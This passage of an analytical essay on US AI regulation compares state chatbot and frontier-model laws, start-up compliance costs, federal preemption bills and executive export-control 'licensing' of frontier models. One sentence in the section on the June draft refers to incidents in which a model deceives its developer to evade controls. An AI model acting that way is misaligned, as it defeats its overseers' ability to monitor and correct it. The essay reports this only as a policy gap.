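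Adam's Law is evidence of the opposite. OpenAI negotiated with its authors and then supported it, and an OpenAI spokesperson said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved" (Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). A year earlier, OpenAI had backed efforts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The resulting law is much stricter than SB 243. It gives families a right to sue and lets public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

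Forlini also reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18. The exemption is only partial, and any company that bars children can use it. Such a company avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and audits, but it must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so.

### How much the rules cost a small developer

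The laws regulate whoever offers the chatbot to the public, regardless of who built the underlying model. A small company that licenses a model therefore bears the legal risk, though Orrick points out that it may have little control over how the model behaves. Bills in Utah and Nebraska would have covered only chatbots with at least a million monthly users, but the laws in the five states compared here have no such general threshold.

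Adam's Law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from audits until 2032. Larger companies need their first audit by 2029, or before launch for a new chatbot, and another every two years. Smaller companies must still follow the rest of the law. If the risk assessments, parental controls and interface tests cost $200,000 a year, a start-up with $2 million in yearly revenue would spend 10% of it on them. The maximum fines are the same for companies of every size, so the same start-up could be fined up to $10 million, five times its yearly revenue, for one negligent violation affecting 2,000 children.

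A start-up group told legislators that the costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups, according to *SB 1119* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This was a forecast by a group with an interest in the outcome, made before the new duties began. The arithmetic supports it for companies that serve children. A small company can avoid most of the costs by barring children, which could leave teenagers to the largest developers. That would entrench those developers, but confirming it would take figures on which companies still serve minors after July 2027.

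A company could also avoid age checks by treating every user as a child. This would be costly for a companion app because the time limits would then apply to adults too, until the company had actual knowledge that a user was not a child.

### What companies changed, and whether children are safer

The best-known changes were national and came before most of the laws took effect. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI and Meta barred minors from their chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, although Meta's restriction covered only its AI characters, not its general assistant. Lawsuits and bad publicity are at least as likely as the statutes to have caused these changes. The companies restricted who could use a product instead of withdrawing it from particular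 states, but they would have had little reason to leave a state yet, since nine of the twelve states' laws start in 2027.

For the same reason, there can be no evidence yet that the laws in those nine states reduce harm. A study of New York, California or Hawaii could cover 13 months at most. Researchers would also struggle to find a state for comparison, because a company that protects children in every state changes its product in all of them. The number of deaths linked to chatbots is small enough to rise or fall by chance from one year to the next, and many things besides a chatbot contribute to a suicide.

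Some laws require reports that should provide better information. Oregon makes companies publish the number of crisis referrals each year, and California will require annual reports to the state (Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025)). If a chatbot's referrals doubled, the company might have become better at noticing distress, or more of its users might be in distress. Researchers would also need to know how many people used the chatbot and what happened to those it referred.

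## The contest over a single American rule for AI

Congress can end the differences between state AI laws by overriding them, and its first serious attempt would have done so without replacing them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Senate rules keep provisions with little connection to the budget out of such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

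In June, 260 state legislators from both parties signed a letter against the moratorium. They argued that states had to deal with harms that Congress had not addressed, and that nobody could foresee what rules AI would need over the next ten years. On July 1 the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because even the moratorium's main sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a last compromise failed. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the move to strike it, objected that Congress had not yet passed federal protections for children and privacy. She might have accepted preemption if it had come with such protections.

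By November, Republicans were again seeking votes for preemption, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to include it in the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of that bill too.

### What the December 2025 order could do

President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until Congress passes one, for action against the most onerous state laws.

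An executive order cannot void a state law. The US Constitution, treaties, federal statutes and regulations authorised by statute override conflicting state laws. In an executive order, the president can direct federal officials to use powers they already have, so each part of the December order depends on a court or on an earlier act of Congress.

| What the order set in motion | What it depends on |
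|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws | a judge agreeing that the law is unconstitutional or already preempted |
| Loss of some broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws | the terms Congress set for the broadband programme |
| Conditions on other federal grants | the terms Congress set for each grant |
| A possible disclosure standard for AI models from the Federal Communications Commission | whether Congress gave the commission any authority over AI models |
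| A Federal Trade Commission statement that deception law overrides some state rules | courts accepting that reading of the law |

One argument suggested for the task force is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce beyond their states' borders. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state law that requires frontier AI developers to publish safety plans has a similar reach.

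The order's exception for child safety applies only to the bill that White House advisers were to draft for Congress. That bill was not to override state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a state's companion chatbot law, or the Commerce Department from listing one as onerous, although either would be politically awkward.

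The order also gave the president's AI adviser, then the venture capitalist David Sacks, a role in choosing which state laws to challenge and in drafting the national bill. An investor in technology companies has an obvious interest in those choices. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that interest establishes only a motive for capture.

### Colorado's law, replaced before it began

The order singled out one state law, Colorado's, which Governor Jared Polis had signed in May 2024. The law covered "high-risk" systems, those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. It required developers of such systems, and businesses using them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Many of those businesses also had to assess each system's impact every year, though the law exempted most businesses with fewer than 50 employees from this requirement. When Polis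 signed the law, he worried about a patchwork of state rules and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

They had trouble agreeing how, and in August 2025 they postponed the start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, arguing among other things that it would interfere with its models' output. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, objecting that the act treated people unequally because it penalised unintended differences between groups but allowed deliberate ones meant to increase diversity. In the December order, Trump had similarly complained that the act might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

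In May, Colorado's legislature replaced the act with a narrower one, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination. It mainly requires businesses to tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, to explain a bad outcome, and to let them correct errors and ask for a human review.

Colorado's businesses and governor had wanted changes to the 2024 act for two years before the Justice Department got involved, so federal pressure doesn't fully explain the state's decision to replace it. The lawsuit probably made legislators act sooner. The state gave up the act before a court could decide whether it was lawful. Nobody can measure the act's effect on jobs, prices or discrimination either, because no company ever had to obey it. Companies that prepared early lost the money they spent, as some did in Europe when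 the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The new law gives rejected applicants a right to an explanation, but it replaces one that was meant to prevent unfair rejections.

### How much the patchwork costs

Trump's order states that fifty different state regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", but doesn't estimate how much harder. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it preempts state laws, because a patchwork of rules has proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies.

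The best-known estimate of such costs comes from the debate over privacy. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated that fifty state privacy laws would cost businesses outside each state between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. Privacy is a reasonable precedent for supporters of a single AI law to cite, but the estimate is hard to believe. Trebbi and colleagues estimated that American businesses spent at most $289 billion in 2014 on compliance staff and equipment for all federal, state and local rules. The cost of differences between state privacy laws alone would equal about a third of that, before adjusting for inflation. The estimate also assumed that all fifty states would pass privacy laws. Four years later, fewer than half had done so, and many of those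 had copied one another.

The cost of complying with AI laws depends on which ones apply to a company. A hypothetical start-up with 30 employees and $4 million in revenue sells a hiring tool and a companion chatbot. It has no obligations under the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, because it trains no frontier model, but it may have substantial obligations under Colorado's new law and a dozen chatbot laws. If legal advice and product changes cost $15,000 for each of these 13 laws, the total is $195,000, or nearly 5% of revenue. A single national law costing $40,000 would bring that down to 1%. A frontier developer with $5 billion in revenue could spend a hundred times as much as the start-up on the state laws that apply to it, and that would be only 0.4% of its revenue.

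### The June draft and its three-year ceiling

The start-up would have gained little from the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, one of several federal proposals in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the 269-page draft in June. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Bloomberg Government, they presented it as a way to protect Americans, support innovation and keep the country's lead.

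The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy one (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Chatbot laws and Colorado's law mostly concern use. The three frontier laws concern development, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists them among those the draft could preempt. So the draft would have removed the state laws that cost small firms least and left most of the expensive ones in place. A partial exception is a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which affects some smaller companies and would also have been overridden.

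In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks much like those the states require. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, so a thirty-day violation could have cost $30 million, or 6% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and 0.6% for one with $5 billion. The three states cap fines per violation rather than per day, at $1 million for a first violation.

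The draft covered fewer developers than the state laws but defined reportable incidents more broadly in one respect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company would have counted as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, whereas the states place light duties on developers of any size. An incident could have been reportable without causing actual harm, so the draft might have covered cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, which California's law missed. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, and a federal ceiling would have stopped states from adding them.

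Trahan's office described the frontier laws as "federalized" and pointed out that state attorneys general could still enforce the national standards. Safety groups saw the draft as a loss. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn what is now a floor for state AI laws "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but judged that its preemption made it harmful on balance.

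### From a ceiling to a floor in six months

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left deployment and use to the states (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would still override state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

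The same month, a coalition of safety, consumer and family groups asked senators for the opposite. Their letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called for standards set by government instead of by the companies, mandatory independent audits, and "a strong floor" that leaves states free to go further. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Their main fear was that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

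By December 4, the three main House and Senate proposals had all dropped preemption of stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Government's power over models | Party support |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | overrides laws on model development for three years | enforces published safety frameworks through fines | both |
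| FRONTIER Act, July | overrides new laws on audits, incidents and risk disclosure | can suspend development or deployment | both |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | stronger laws survive | can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Democratic |
| MONITOR Act | stronger laws survive | must approve a model before release | Democratic |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | stronger laws survive | sets safety standards, tests models and can block release | both, with one Republican |

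The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, placing government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable for unintended harm their models did to other people. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in a joint release from her office (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards.

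A floor also suits this bill because state laws would apply before most of its measures took effect. Those measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, though the power to halt a dangerous model would start almost at once. A ceiling that took effect on the first day would leave developers with neither set of duties for a year and a half.

Under a floor, companies can never be sure the rules are complete. A developer that meets the federal standard one year may face a new state audit rule the next. For a frontier developer, this is mostly an irritation as long as one set of practices can satisfy all the rules. It matters more if states start to impose incompatible requirements, such as audits by different registered auditors. Investors may also hesitate to fund a small company if they think a future state law could close its largest market. A ceiling removes that risk and lets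 a start-up design for one set of rules. But it makes everyone depend on the national government to correct mistakes, which can be slow. For example, CPSC had still not reviewed the lead limits for toys by January 2026.

As a middle course, Congress could set a federal ceiling and let states apply for exemptions, as it did for toys, or override state rules only on matters where federal rules are already in force. If it covered chatbots and hiring tools, where small firms' costs lie, either approach would save those firms more than the June draft would have. But it would not be easy to pass, because state legislators and parents are least willing to give up the laws on those products.

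### A licensing system without a licensing law

While Congress argued about state power, the executive branch began to decide when companies could release their best models. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a framework that let developers voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was covered (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before release, though the order explicitly states that it does not create a licence.

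Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Fable 5, the public version of the more powerful Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using it. Anthropic restored both models on July 1. Meanwhile, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

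In a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, Conner (2026) argues that all this amounts to licensing in practice. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether developers may also share a model with foreign governments. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached much the same conclusion. The commentator had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory.

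"Licensing" describes the practical effect better than the legal form. After June, developers know that the government may make them withdraw a model they have released, which gives them a strong reason to seek approval first, even though no statute requires it.

The government may have had good reason for caution. Anthropic had publicised Mythos's unusual skill at finding security flaws, and the company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that principle but calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without a visible standard. The withdrawal may also have been meant to punish Anthropic for trying to limit military use of its models, but the evidence is circumstantial. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but officials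 also restricted GPT-5.6, whose developer had much better relations with the White House.

### Who can object, and who benefits

A federal agency making an ordinary regulation must publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, and anyone the rule harms can challenge it in court. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* criticises the June order for bypassing that process in favour of broad executive discretion. Export-control law makes the problem worse because Congress exempted most decisions under it from public comment and the usual court review. A developer can still bring a constitutional claim, but it would be suing officials who will decide on its next model.

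Anthropic has shown that a rich company can fight, with mixed results. In its separate dispute with the Pentagon, one federal court found a supply-chain designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September 2026. A start-up could hardly afford two such cases. If it spent $5 million a month and had no other product to sell, it would spend about $3.2 million without revenue during a 19-day withdrawal like Anthropic's. Its investors could also pull out if they didn't know whether the ban would last 19 days or a year.

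Others have even less chance to object. A university that was not among GPT-5.6's first users had no published criteria to meet, and a campaign group that thinks the government's test is too lenient cannot see it.

The restrictions hit two of the leading developers, so their first effects did not favour incumbents as a class. Customers on the approved list gained an advantage over competitors that had to wait. Stratfor expects Chinese developers to gain abroad if American models are slow to arrive. In the longer run, the system favours companies that can keep staff in Washington and find out informally what officials want. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls it a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in one company at a time. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that firms spend less on lobbying when they answer to several agencies. Here, however, a few officials can decide whether a product worth billions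 reaches the market, so developers have a strong reason to lobby them.

None of this proves capture. Nobody has shown that a developer arranged a rival's restriction, and a government that punishes a company for its politics is abusing its power, but that doesn't mean an industry has captured it. Still, an unpublished system would make capture very hard to detect. Carpenter and Moss ask critics to show that policy moved away from the public interest, and critics can't do that without knowing the policy.

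The MONITOR Act would turn much of current practice into law, according to Hashim and colleagues. That would help anyone contesting a refusal, provided the act included published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. It would also make permanent the kind of control over entry that Stigler expected industries to seek. All three December proposals would put their regulator inside the Commerce Department, which forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. If that regulator became too friendly with the companies, or too obedient to a president, state laws would be the main remaining check, which gives even people who dislike fragmentation a reason to support a floor.

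### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Their victory makes a bare moratorium very unlikely and a federal safety law more likely, but it does not settle the argument over preemption. Trump can veto any bill, and his December 2025 order still commits the administration to a national standard that overrides conflicting state laws. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, which means many Republican votes. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking. He or others may ask for some preemption in return for their support.

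The proposals also have little time left in the current Congress. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on December 3, and any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws and Colorado's replacement act all take effect on January 1, 2027, before the new Congress meets.

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has already told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Illinois's audit requirement begins a year later.
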